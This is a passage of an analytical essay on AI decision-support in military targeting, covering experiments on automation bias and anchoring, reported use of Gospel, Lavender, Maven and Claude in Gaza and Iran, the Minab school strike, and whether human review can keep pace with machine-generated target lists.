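In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 officers in training at the Australian Defence Force Academy on a task closer to combat. The trainees controlled a simulated remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 video clips and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. The rules allowed them to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

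Some clips had correct or incorrect labels that imitated the output of AI object-recognition software. Neither kind of label had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. The object the person held did have an effect. In one set of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera, and trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when it was a camera.

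The published estimates suggest how large that difference was. If the model was an ordinary logistic regression, as its format suggests, the estimate for the sharper clips is:

log-odds of a correct decision = 0.84 − 1.72 × device

The formula codes the device as −1 for a rifle and +1 for a camera. With the other variables at their averages, it implies that about 93 per cent of decisions were correct when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when the stranger had a camera, so trainees would have shot the person with the camera about seven times in ten. In the blurrier clips, the figures would be 82 and 14 per cent. Correct labels could have improved accuracy considerably, but the experiment detected no benefit from them.

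The labels may still have had some effect. For correct labels in the sharper clips, the estimate was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.41 to 0.41. For someone with an even chance of deciding correctly, that range includes changes of up to about ten percentage points in either direction. With 81 trainees, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

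Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. They had warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. People also tend to trust what they see for themselves, especially when the stakes are high. The officer in the apartment case can't rely on her eyes in the same way, because no camera shows her how many people are asleep behind the walls.

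Being able to check the advice may matter most. Holbrook and colleagues (2024) briefly showed people images, then asked them to decide, in a simulation, whether to kill. Participants often changed their first choice when a machine disagreed, even though its advice was random. They had only a fading memory to check the advice against, while the Australian trainees had the video in front of them. The two experiments also differed in their participants, machines and warnings, so the comparison is only suggestive. If checking does matter most, low rates of automation bias in tasks with visible evidence give little reason to expect the same for casualty forecasts, which an officer usually can't check by looking.

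### Better judgement or mere reassurance?

The second experiment in *Black Box Warfare* gave participants more information. According to the reader's comment at Schneier on Security, the screen showed three items of source data for each strike. Shereshevsky writes that the extra detail eliminated the gap in approvals between human and machine sources. The study's abstract makes the weaker claim that explanations reduced aversion, and adds that they promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the machine's recommendations.

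A smaller gap doesn't show that people judged better. In the invented example with 60 approvals for the machine and 75 for the analysts, the gap would close if the machine's approvals rose to 75, or if more detail made officers warier of the analysts and their approvals fell to 60. A rise in approvals of the machine's strikes could mean that officers used the sources to test the recommendation, or only that seeing three sources reassured them.

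To tell these apart, researchers could mix flawed files in with sound ones. In a flawed file for the communications room, two intercepts might place the radio on the third floor while another places it in the building next door. Officers who read the sources should notice the conflict. The invented figures below show approvals per 100 officers.

| | Sound files | Flawed files | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
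| No sources shown | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Sources shown, and officers use them | 80 | 15 | 65 |
| Sources shown, and officers feel reassured | 80 | 60 | 20 |

If the researchers used only files without flaws, they would record 80 approvals whether officers had read the sources or merely felt reassured by seeing them. Including flawed files lets the researchers tell the two apart, because officers who use the sources become better at separating good strikes from bad ones, while reassured officers approve 20 more of each.

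As another check, researchers could show some participants an empty explanation, with three sources that look technical but add nothing, such as the names of the sensors and the times at which the software processed their data. If approvals rise as much as they do with real evidence, the appearance of an explanation is enough to raise them. Researchers could also ask participants for their reasons and see whether they mention the conflicting intercept. They could record confidence too, to see whether officers feel more certain without catching more flaws.

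Three consistent intercepts can properly make the officer more confident that the radio is on the third floor, and this may increase the military advantage she expects. But the intercepts contain no information about who lives upstairs. To test proportionality judgements, researchers also need to vary the expected harm. They could keep the intercepts the same and raise the expected deaths from three to nine. If officers who see the intercepts respond less to the additional deaths than officers who don't, their confidence about the target may be making them more confident about the whole strike. A test that only measures how well people identify targets would show an improvement and miss this effect.

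Research outside the military suggests the results may be mixed. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. They add that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The detail in *Black Box Warfare* may have helped participants think, as its abstract claims, but approval rates alone would not show this.

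### Can an officer reject the advice but keep its number?

A forecast may still influence an officer who distrusts the tool that made it. In an experiment from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, in front of participants and then asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The participants had no reason to think the number on the wheel was related to the answer, but the median estimate was 25 per cent among those who had seen 10 and 45 per cent among those who had seen 65.

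A simple index describes how strongly the first number pulled the answers:

anchoring index = difference between the estimates ÷ difference between the anchors

Here it is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. A value of 0 would mean the wheel had no influence, and 1 would mean the estimates differed by as much as the wheel's numbers did.

Anchoring makes the finding of algorithm aversion less reassuring, because a machine's estimate may influence people even when they reject its advice. An officer might reject a machine's recommendation because she doesn't trust its count of residents, ask for a smaller bomb and then estimate the deaths herself. The record would show that she rejected the machine's advice, even if its number had influenced her estimate.

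The experiments on Israeli personnel, West Point cadets and Australian trainees did not isolate anchoring. *Black Box Warfare* included strikes with different levels of collateral damage, but more expected deaths are a good reason to approve fewer strikes, so lower approval would not by itself show anchoring. To detect it, researchers need to change an irrelevant number and keep the relevant facts the same.

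The researchers could do this with the apartment building by first showing one group of officers a forecast of three deaths and another group a forecast of 15. They would then tell both groups to ignore the forecast because it came from faulty data. Both groups would next receive the corrected count of residents and the other figures, which together imply nine deaths. If the groups gave median estimates of seven and 11, the index would be (11 − 7) ÷ (15 − 3), or about 0.33.

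With facts this precise, many officers would do the calculation and avoid anchoring on the forecast. A more realistic version would have them estimate the number of residents from imagery, phone data and a report of displaced families. Researchers should also ask officers whether the expected harm is excessive, since the discredited forecast could affect that judgement even in those who estimate the deaths correctly.

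### From a short survey to a night shift

Each cadet made ten decisions, and the whole survey took a median of 12 minutes. The Australian trainees watched 12 clips of around 20 seconds each, or about four minutes of video. An officer may use the same tool every night for months, and her trust in it will change with experience.

Repetition could increase automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. About half of the advice in the aircraft experiment was wrong, and an army would be unlikely to keep a tool with that record. Suppose a targeting tool is right 98 times out of 100, and properly checking each recommendation takes 25 minutes. An officer would spend about 41 hours confirming the 98 good recommendations to catch the two bad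 ones. She might well begin to check less carefully, and a ten-round survey could not detect that change.

Experience can also reduce trust. Dobos and colleagues cite research in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. But an officer finds out about an algorithm's mistakes only if someone investigates the strikes and tells her the results. Otherwise her trust could grow, even if seeing one mistake would have made her wary.

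The aircraft experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice. It could not test errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In the apartment case, the tool might omit the clinic that depends on the damaged power line, and the officer might not think of it because she has come to expect the screen to show everything important. An experiment could measure this by leaving out a known danger and counting how many participants ask about it.

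Time pressure in a survey doesn't reproduce fatigue well. Having seven seconds to identify an aircraft makes the task harder, but the participant is probably rested and will soon be finished. An officer at the end of a ten-hour shift may be less able to concentrate on each file, even if she has more time for it. She may rely more on the machine to save effort, or she may refuse complicated strikes because she no longer trusts herself to understand them.

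These experiments largely left out the pressures of rank and orders. A participant who rejects the machine's advice does not have to justify the decision to a superior. Kahn and colleagues point out that even people with no bias of their own could come to rely on AI too much because they are following standard procedures. A cadet who rejected a bad recommendation in the survey might approve it if her headquarters expected 50 approvals a night. Conversely, a commander who demanded careful explanations could improve the decisions of officers who would otherwise be careless.

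This may help to reconcile *Black Box Warfare* with testimony from the war in Gaza. One Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine and Local Call of spending about 20 seconds on a proposed target, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), although Israel disputes the outlets' description of the system. People can be wary of a machine in an experiment yet approve its proposals quickly when ordered to keep up. Participants may also have been more careful because they knew researchers were studying them, as another reader at Schneier on Security suggested.

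Nobody dies when a participant approves a strike in an experiment, whereas real deaths give an officer a reason to shift the blame. Dobos and colleagues discuss moral buffering, in which people use a machine's recommendation to protect themselves from guilt, often without realising it. A participant in a simulation has little guilt to escape, so the experiment may underestimate this temptation. But an officer who expects to live with the decision for the rest of her life may also examine the file more closely than a cadet earning course credit.

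Kahn and colleagues recommend studying mid-career and senior officers, and suggest experiments with teams to test the effect of procedures. A military exercise could do both. Researchers would place flawed files among sound ones over a full shift. An experienced officer would make the decisions while staff answered questions and, on some nights, a superior pressed for speed. Researchers could then compare how many flawed files the officer catches in the first hour and in the tenth.

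## What do Gaza and Iran show about approval in practice?

In Gaza and Iran, officers approved strikes under pressures that the experiments left out, such as orders from superiors and a queue of other targets. Most of the files are secret, so outsiders rely on official statements, a few leaked orders and people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The evidence is therefore much better on some points than on others.

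### Nine deaths, five explanations

Suppose the large bomb hits the apartment building and kills nine residents. Investigators would need the file on the strike to determine what, if anything, went wrong, because they can't tell from the death toll alone.

| What the file shows | What failed |
|---|---|
| The radio was in the building next door | Identification of the target |
| The radio was there, but the staff forecast three deaths | Casualty estimate |
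| The staff forecast nine deaths, and the officer approved because the limit was 20 | Threshold, which took the place of the weighing |
| The staff forecast nine deaths, and the officer approved although she knew the dawn assault was off | Weighing |
| The staff forecast nine deaths, the assault was imminent and no feasible alternative existed | Possibly nothing |

The death toll for a whole war combines deaths from strikes in every row. The Washington Post reported that Gaza's health ministry had counted about 45,000 deaths by December 2024, more than half of them women and children. The ministry doesn't separate civilians from fighters, and the Israeli military disputes its data.

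Figures for single strikes are more useful. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, cites 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023. Airwars, which documented the strikes, had never recorded more than about a fifth as many in a comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier. A high limit on civilian harm, bad estimates or both could explain that pattern, but a handful of accidents could not.

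### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, mainly finds places. The Washington Post describes it as machine-learning software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits. An analyst vets each set of coordinates. If it passes, a senior officer adds it to a "target bank".

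Lavender scores how likely a person is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, three people familiar with the systems told the Post. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant raises the score, as does frequently changing address or phone number. Both signs have innocent explanations, especially in a war that keeps forcing people to move.

Neither output measures military advantage. A score of 90 may mean that a man is very probably a member of Hamas, but he could still be a lookout whose death would hardly affect the fighting.

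The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) announced in November 2023 that Gospel had helped to find targets in Gaza, but it contests the published accounts of Lavender. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said the "system" was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. The 16 soldiers and officials who discussed such databases with Kingsley partly support this, since they described Lavender as listing the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants. The Post's sources, however, described a program that makes predictions. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully test the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

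### Twenty seconds or five hours

The claim that analysts spent about 20 seconds on a target comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Its sources called themselves a "rubber stamp" and put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent. The Washington Post reports that vetting recommendations from Gospel and Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Both accounts can be true, because the amount of verification varied between units, according to at least eight officers who spoke to Kingsley. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him discuss his role in Hamas's military wing, while three officers said that other units accepted a listing in Lavender as enough.

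According to the Post's sources, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction before the war, but only one at its outset. They also said that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people with no corroboration. One person said that at certain times analysts had to confirm only that the target was male. If Lavender flagged 1,000 people and 100 of them were not militants, that check would remove any women among the 100 but none of the men.

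The Israeli military denies that any of this was policy. It says that analysts must examine each target independently, and it told Kingsley that superiors would have overruled anyone who relied on Lavender alone. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two sides' accounts "at least partially consonant". Both sides say that a person handles each target after software has screened it, but they disagree about what that person does. Neither side's evidence settles this, because a directive may not reflect what tired soldiers did at night, and the three officers who testified may not be representative of the whole army.

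Where the 20-second accounts are accurate, the failure came in identifying the target, before anyone could weigh civilian harm. If the man was not a militant and was taking no part in the fighting, he was a civilian, and there was no military advantage to weigh against the deaths of his family.

### Twenty civilians for a junior fighter

The evidence on thresholds is firmer, because Kingsley and other reporters reviewed military records and verified the orders with officers who knew about them. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers killed up to 1,200 people in Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, Israel's military leadership gave mid-ranking officers the authority to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, even when the target was among the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often had to conclude that no civilian would be hurt before they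 could approve a strike. Sometimes they could risk up to five civilian deaths, and only rarely ten or more.

Other sources give somewhat different numbers. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, told The Washington Post that the limit was about 15 civilians for a low-level Hamas member. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, recalled that the ratio in 2014 was one civilian to one high-level militant. All these accounts describe a large increase.

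The reported limits were far higher for the most senior targets. Four officers told Kingsley that senior generals, and sometimes politicians, approved strikes endangering more than 100 civilians to kill a handful of Hamas leaders. Three of the officers named Ibrahim Biari, a commander who died in October 2023 in a strike that Airwars estimates killed at least 125 other people.

The IDF acknowledges that its rules of engagement changed, citing the scale of Hamas's attack, the group's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. But it says its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each target, and that it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. The leaked order doesn't contradict this, because it permitted strikes that risked 20 deaths but didn't require them.

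It matters whether officers still weighed the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage of each strike. The generals who set the limit on 7 October could not have done this for strikes that nobody had yet proposed. A dozen officers recalled that some colleagues became less strict about protocol after the attack, while some commanders tried hard to maintain standards. Another order, issued on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger a combined total of up to 500 civilians a day. Officials called it a cap, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, saw a risk that mid-ranking officers would treat it as a quota. The leadership dropped the daily limit two days later, leaving officers free to approve as many strikes as they thought lawful.

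From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when striking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. The ten-civilian limit was half the earlier one but still well above the usual pre-war limit.

The military also loosened its precautions. In 2014, the air force twice phoned neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, then dropped a small warning projectile on his house. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, the air force dropped a one-ton bomb without warning on the house where he was visiting his siblings, killing him, 20 relatives and at least one neighbour. A warning might well have let him escape again, but the officers would still have needed to consider using a smaller bomb or waiting until he left. The military confirmed that it had targeted a member of Islamic Jihad but gave no further details,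 so outsiders cannot tell how many deaths the officers expected.

### Counting phones instead of people

According to 17 soldiers and officials who spoke to Kingsley, officers routinely estimated civilian presence from phone activity. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size. It compared current phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with pre-war levels, and officers assumed that the residents of a given building had left at the same rate as everyone around them. In simplified form:

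expected occupants = pre-war residents × (current phone use ÷ pre-war phone use)

The Malaka family's house in Gaza City shows how the formula can undercount. Sixteen people lived there before the war. By 16 November 2023 most of the neighbourhood had left, but dozens of relatives had moved in, and two surviving brothers counted 52 people who were inside when the bomb fell. If phone use had dropped to a quarter of its old level, the formula would have given four occupants. Even if nobody had left the area, it would have given 16. The brothers say that at least 42 people died. The military told the Times that it was aiming at a tunnel.

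For a more careful check, officers sometimes listened through a target's hacked phone to learn who was nearby, or traced the phones of a building's pre-war residents, which could take more than an hour. In the Malaka case, tracing phones might have made matters worse, because phone service had failed across Gaza several hours earlier and the house could have looked empty.

A soldier told The Washington Post about a cruder use of the same data. His unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The analysts divided the number of people apparently in a district by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

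Screening by the percentage of residents who remain is strange, because a tower that once housed 400 people would pass with 100 still inside, while a house that once held eight would fail with four. A commander who saw only the colour would not know how many people were in the building.

Kingsley reports that senior US special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model from November 2023, and that Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to check for civilians with drones. Estimates also became outdated. In one attempt to kill a money changer, nobody had checked his location for seven hours before the strike. He had already left, and the strike killed two women. Eleven officers said that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilian dead, so almost nobody could find out how wrong the model was.

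The military did not address questions about the model in its statement to the Times. It told the Post that its AI tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". That could be true of some tools. The Post's sources also describe software that counts people in drone footage, which may well be more accurate than a table of pre-war residents. But the military seldom counts the dead, so it has little evidence for the claim.

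### Was the review or the limit to blame?

Kahn and colleagues, who ran an experiment with West Point cadets, mention the view that the level of risk commanders accepted in Gaza mattered more than hasty review. Experts quoted by +972 Magazine similarly attributed the killing to deliberate human decisions, not to machines acting beyond their operators' control.

A rough calculation suggests that lowering the limit on civilian deaths can save far more civilians than reviewing targets carefully. Suppose a staff proposes 100 strikes on junior fighters in their homes. Five are forecast to kill one civilian each, five to kill two each, and so on up to 20, for a total of 1,050 civilian deaths. If a tenth of the targets are not fighters and careful review removes them all, the total falls by about a tenth. If the army instead lowers its limit from 20 civilian deaths per strike to five, only 25 strikes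 remain, and the total falls to 75.

This works only if the forecasts are right. If the true tolls were ten times higher, as they could have been at the Malaka house, those 25 strikes would kill 750 people while every file showed five deaths or fewer. The view noted by Kahn and colleagues is therefore persuasive about hasty identity checks but less persuasive about the casualty estimate, because a low limit depends on that estimate. Review is still useful under a permissive limit, since an officer with half an hour for a file might have refused many strikes that the limit allowed.

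### Maven and Claude in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir that gathers satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence in one place. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the system helped identify priority targets and choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, publicly confirmed the use of AI tools and said people kept final authority over what to strike and when.

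The role of Claude, Anthropic's large language model, is less certain. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A point of interest can become a target after someone examines it, so the two descriptions may refer to the same work. But they differ on how much of the choice is left to people, and public evidence doesn't settle which is accurate.

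Cooper's assurance that people kept the final authority would be true whether officers exercised real judgement or only gave formal approval. It leaves out what the approving officers saw, how long they had to decide and how many strikes they refused.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies AI in war, raised a different problem in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He said that commanders use such systems mainly to produce as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory. A proportionality judgement therefore still needs someone to assess the military advantage of each strike.

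### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iran said that at least 168 people died, a UN-backed fact-finding mission counted more than 150 deaths, and US investigators reportedly put the number of children killed at 123. On 7 March, President Trump said, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". Within days, news outlets reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found that American forces were probably responsible.

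Early accounts blamed people and old data. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, wrote that the site was probably a "deliberate" target, one that analysts choose well in advance and keep on a list that military lawyers can examine. He wrote that human analysts missed both changes in satellite images and public information about the school, which a simple internet search might have revealed.

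In September 2026, Bloomberg published a fuller account based on unnamed officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. Several outlets repeated this account, so they do not independently confirm it. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* gives the sequence. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military compound it had once belonged to. Images from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019, a US analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Others later reviewed the building but did not update the entry, and in 2026 it was still listed as a military facility.

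The investigators also criticised how the military had prepared for the war. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped staff do hours of work on target lists in minutes. The Pentagon had cut the teams that study civilian surroundings and suggest less harmful options, and none of their members reviewed the site. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence.

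Palantir replied that it is "not responsible for the underlying data" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. There is no evidence that AI independently chose the school. The company's reply is compatible with the investigators' criticism, because staff can rely too much on a program that works as designed if they expect it to do something it was not built to do. The staff saw no warning and took that as a sign that the data was sound, which was an error of omission in the terms used in the experiments. Palantir later added tools that look for intelligence that would disqualify a target, and a person familiar with them said they had already found some anomalies.

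The failure at Minab was therefore in identifying the target. A school in ordinary use is not a lawful target, but a commander who relied on the false entry could have weighed the strike conscientiously and still approved it. The presumption of civilian use in cases of doubt gives no protection if the evidence that would cause doubt is in another database.

A proper casualty estimate might still have exposed the mistake. Anyone estimating who was in the building on a school day would have had reason to check recent images, where a playground showed that there were children inside and that the building was not a barracks. The accounts published so far do not include the forecast the planners used, identify the officer who approved the strike or establish whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior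 intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and that the United States had committed a war crime by launching it, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. The finding is not a conviction, and a White House spokeswoman responded by dismissing the UN Human Rights Council's record. Members of Congress had demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the full investigation was still unpublished in late September.

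### A death in Iraq and a missing record

Investigators can trace the Minab error to a particular database entry, but in an earlier case the US military could not say whether it had used AI at all. On 2 February 2024, US aircraft struck sites in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a deadly attack on an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024).

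Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in a US strike in Iraq that month. American officials later acknowledged killing him by mistake and sent a letter of condolence. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about AI, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had involved it.

Without that record, reviewers can't compare strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't. Suppose civilians died in eight of 100 strikes with AI and four of 100 without it. An army that recorded which strikes used AI would have a reason to investigate the difference. Without the record, it would see only that civilians died in 12 of 200 strikes. Also, if engineers found that a model mistook farm sheds for rocket stores, nobody could list the earlier strikes that the mistake had influenced.

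The gap can also affect the officer before the strike. According to The Washington Post, reports to senior commanders in Israel did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and one former official doubted that the people writing the reports always knew. An officer who doesn't know that a model was involved can't ask whether anyone tested it in current conditions.

In al-Rawi's case, the admission of a mistake makes it less likely that an officer foresaw his death and accepted it. It doesn't show whether the staff picked the wrong building, whether they left him out of the casualty estimate, or whether the weapon missed despite being aimed correctly.

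## Can review keep up with speed, volume and AI agents?

An officer may approve strikes that she has not really judged, even if she has no bias towards the machine, has a full record of how her staff used AI and wants to judge well. More files may arrive than she can read. She may weigh each strike properly while the total harm grows far beyond what she would have accepted. Or software may have dropped the best option before the file reached her.

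### Twenty seconds or thirty minutes

According to Just Security's *Unhuman Killings*, the IDF announced in early November 2023 that it had struck more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of the war in Gaza. That is about 444 a day. Brumfiel's (2023) *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* puts the total at more than 22,000 by mid-December. The pace after the first 27 days therefore fell to roughly 240 a day, over a period that included a truce.

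According to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, Israel's targeting directorate entered the war with several thousand targets already on its list and added about 150 a day. The Times of Israel's *IDF says it's using AI to quickly identify and strike new Hamas targets* gives a similar rate, with some 1,200 new targets since the ground offensive began the week before. At 150 a day, the directorate would have added about 4,050 targets in 27 days. Most of the 12,000 must therefore have come from the old list or from other units, so 444 is not the number of targets that AI produced each day.

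The higher figure is the relevant one for a proportionality judgement, because even if an analyst vetted a building in 2022, someone still has to ask who is living there on the night of the strike. The table shows how much reviewing time each rate requires.

| Time per file | 150 new targets a day | 444 strikes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 50 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 5 minutes | 12.5 hours | 37 hours |
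| 30 minutes | 75 hours | 222 hours |

At the 20 seconds per strike that some soldiers reported, one officer could review all of a day's strikes in a morning. At half an hour each, the work would fill 28 eight-hour shifts. That is a lot of people for one task, but an army at war could supply them. The Jerusalem Post visited the Israeli target bank in 2023 and reported 200 trained targeting soldiers there, of whom 28 reviewers would be about a seventh. By November the IDF was speaking of hundreds.

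The American figures support the same conclusion. Kahn and colleagues repeat a claim that 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If that is right, an army could assign 28 of the people it no longer needs to review files, with half an hour for each file, and still cut the cell's staff by about 98 per cent. The comparison concerns how fast and accurately the cell found targets, so it doesn't show that the 20 people also did the legal work of the 2,000.

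Commanders can therefore choose how many reviewers to have, but they have to decide early because training takes time. The Israeli targeting course lasts three months, and an officer with the authority to approve a strike needs far more experience than that. Files also arrive in bursts. If 222 hours of review were spread evenly over 24 hours, about nine people would be busy at any moment. If half of the files arrived within four hours, the army would need 28 people at once, or the queue would grow and someone would start to skim. Adding reviewers also adds more personal standards for what is excessive, and experts already disagree widely about that.

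Some strikes can't wait half an hour. Ynetnews describes a Hamas squad preparing to fire an anti-tank missile at Israeli infantry. A sensor spotted the squad, the target bank matched the detection with other intelligence and a jet struck, all within six minutes. The speed probably saved soldiers' lives, but a strike on a building that has been on the target list for a year doesn't need to be decided that quickly.

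### How many targets did people find before AI?

Accounts of how much AI increased the workload differ greatly. Aviv Kochavi, who headed the IDF until January 2023, said the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. By his figures, the daily rate rose 730-fold. Business Insider traces both numbers to an interview he gave Ynet in June 2023.

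The Jerusalem Post reports that the target bank found and approved about ten targets in ten days before 2019, and about 100 in the same period by 2023. That is a tenfold increase, from a starting rate more than seven times Kochavi's. The two accounts may not cover the same thing, since Kochavi compares an ordinary year in Gaza with days of open war, while the newspaper describes the unit's routine work and also discusses Lebanon.

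Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI. The Post also credits more drones and satellites, and the decision to bring staff from scattered offices into one place. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* questions whether the IDF's software was as sophisticated or autonomous as reports suggested. Both accounts still support the conclusion that staff who once had days for a target now have many more targets, whatever the exact multiple. The Post says the time needed to build the case against a target fell from 24 hours to three minutes.

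Tal Mimran, former legal adviser to the IDF, told NPR that acceleration on this scale leaves reviewers less and less room for real judgement, as Just Security reports. Judging by the table, though, acceleration seems to constrain review when the army finds targets faster without adding reviewers.

### Many lawful strikes

Hiring the 28 reviewers would clear the queue, which would allow more strikes. Shereshevsky considers this growth in capacity a more profound risk than careless approval. He developed the argument with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and says it is theoretical.

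The law of war does not oblige an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back because a strike seemed wrong or pointless, or because they lacked the means to find and hit every target. AI decision support removes much of that practical limit. Shereshevsky illustrates the scale by comparing a human staff that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day.

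In a hypothetical city with 500 lawful targets, each strike would probably kill two civilians, and a reasonable commander would accept two deaths for the advantage in every case. A staff that can prepare only 50 files picks the 50 most valuable targets, and about 100 civilians die. With the software, it prepares all 500 in ten days, and about 1,000 die. Nobody has approved a disproportionate strike, because under the rule a commander weighs harm against advantage for each attack separately, and nobody has to add up the deaths. The extra 450 targets are also less valuable than the first 50, so the army gains less for each civilian it kills.

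Under the rule, earlier strikes can sometimes affect the assessment of the next one. Once the armed group has lost most of its radios, destroying one more may bring little advantage. The expected harm can also grow. According to the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), the worst humanitarian consequences of attacks on civilian infrastructure do not come from the initial strike. If four strikes have cut a hospital's spare power lines, an officer considering a fifth must count the patients who depend on the last line, which she can do only if her file shows the first four strikes. But when families die in 500 separate buildings, the deaths in one building do not make the next strike any less lawful.

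Some evidence suggests that a shortage of targets once restrained armies. The Jerusalem Post reports that in earlier Gaza conflicts the supply of targets fell sharply after the first days, and that only senior figures justified a long search. By 2023, staff could follow up a report that nobody would have pursued before, such as a vague one placing a low-ranking fighter near a "green and orange wall". Just Security likewise argues that AI removed a resource limit on killing junior operatives.

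One objection is that an army in a bitter war would strike widely with or without the software. Kochavi's figures lend this some support, since the IDF attacked only half of the targets that the system produced in 2021, so listing a target did not automatically lead to a strike. In October 2023 the generals loosened the limits on civilian deaths within hours of the Hamas attack, so the army's willingness to strike grew along with its capacity.

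Israel's preparations for the 2026 war with Iran are a better case for the objection. In Ynetnews' *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran*, a military source says the number of targets grew by hundreds of percent in under a year. Some of the additions, such as internal security sites, "didn't interest us" in the twelve-day war of 2025. The article attributes the growth to more staff, Iranian relocations and the wider aim of collapsing Iran's "entire capability chain", and it does not mention AI. Apparently, an army that wants more targets can assign more people to produce them.

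An army without precise targets may also attack less discriminately rather than stop. Air forces burned whole cities in the Second World War without software. If the alternative to 500 separate strikes is shelling the whole district, the longer target list could save lives.

Still, the objection shows only that capacity alone isn't enough to cause the destruction. A general who wants to hit 500 targets but has files on only 50 is limited by the lack of files, and that limit matters most when moral restraint is gone. Shereshevsky leaves open how much destruction would have happened anyway, and says the question needs empirical study. That study would have to compare forces with similar orders and different tools, because in Gaza both affected the destruction at the same time.

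Shereshevsky suggests, among other responses, a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on decision support. States could presume a strike unlawful above a fixed number of civilian deaths, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. The fixed number would not solve the problem he describes, because with a limit of five deaths per strike, all 500 strikes in the invented city would fall within it. Restricting strikes to high-value targets would reduce the total if states could agree on what counts as high value. He adds that either measure could tempt the defending side to move its forces further in among civilians.

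### Options that never reach the officer

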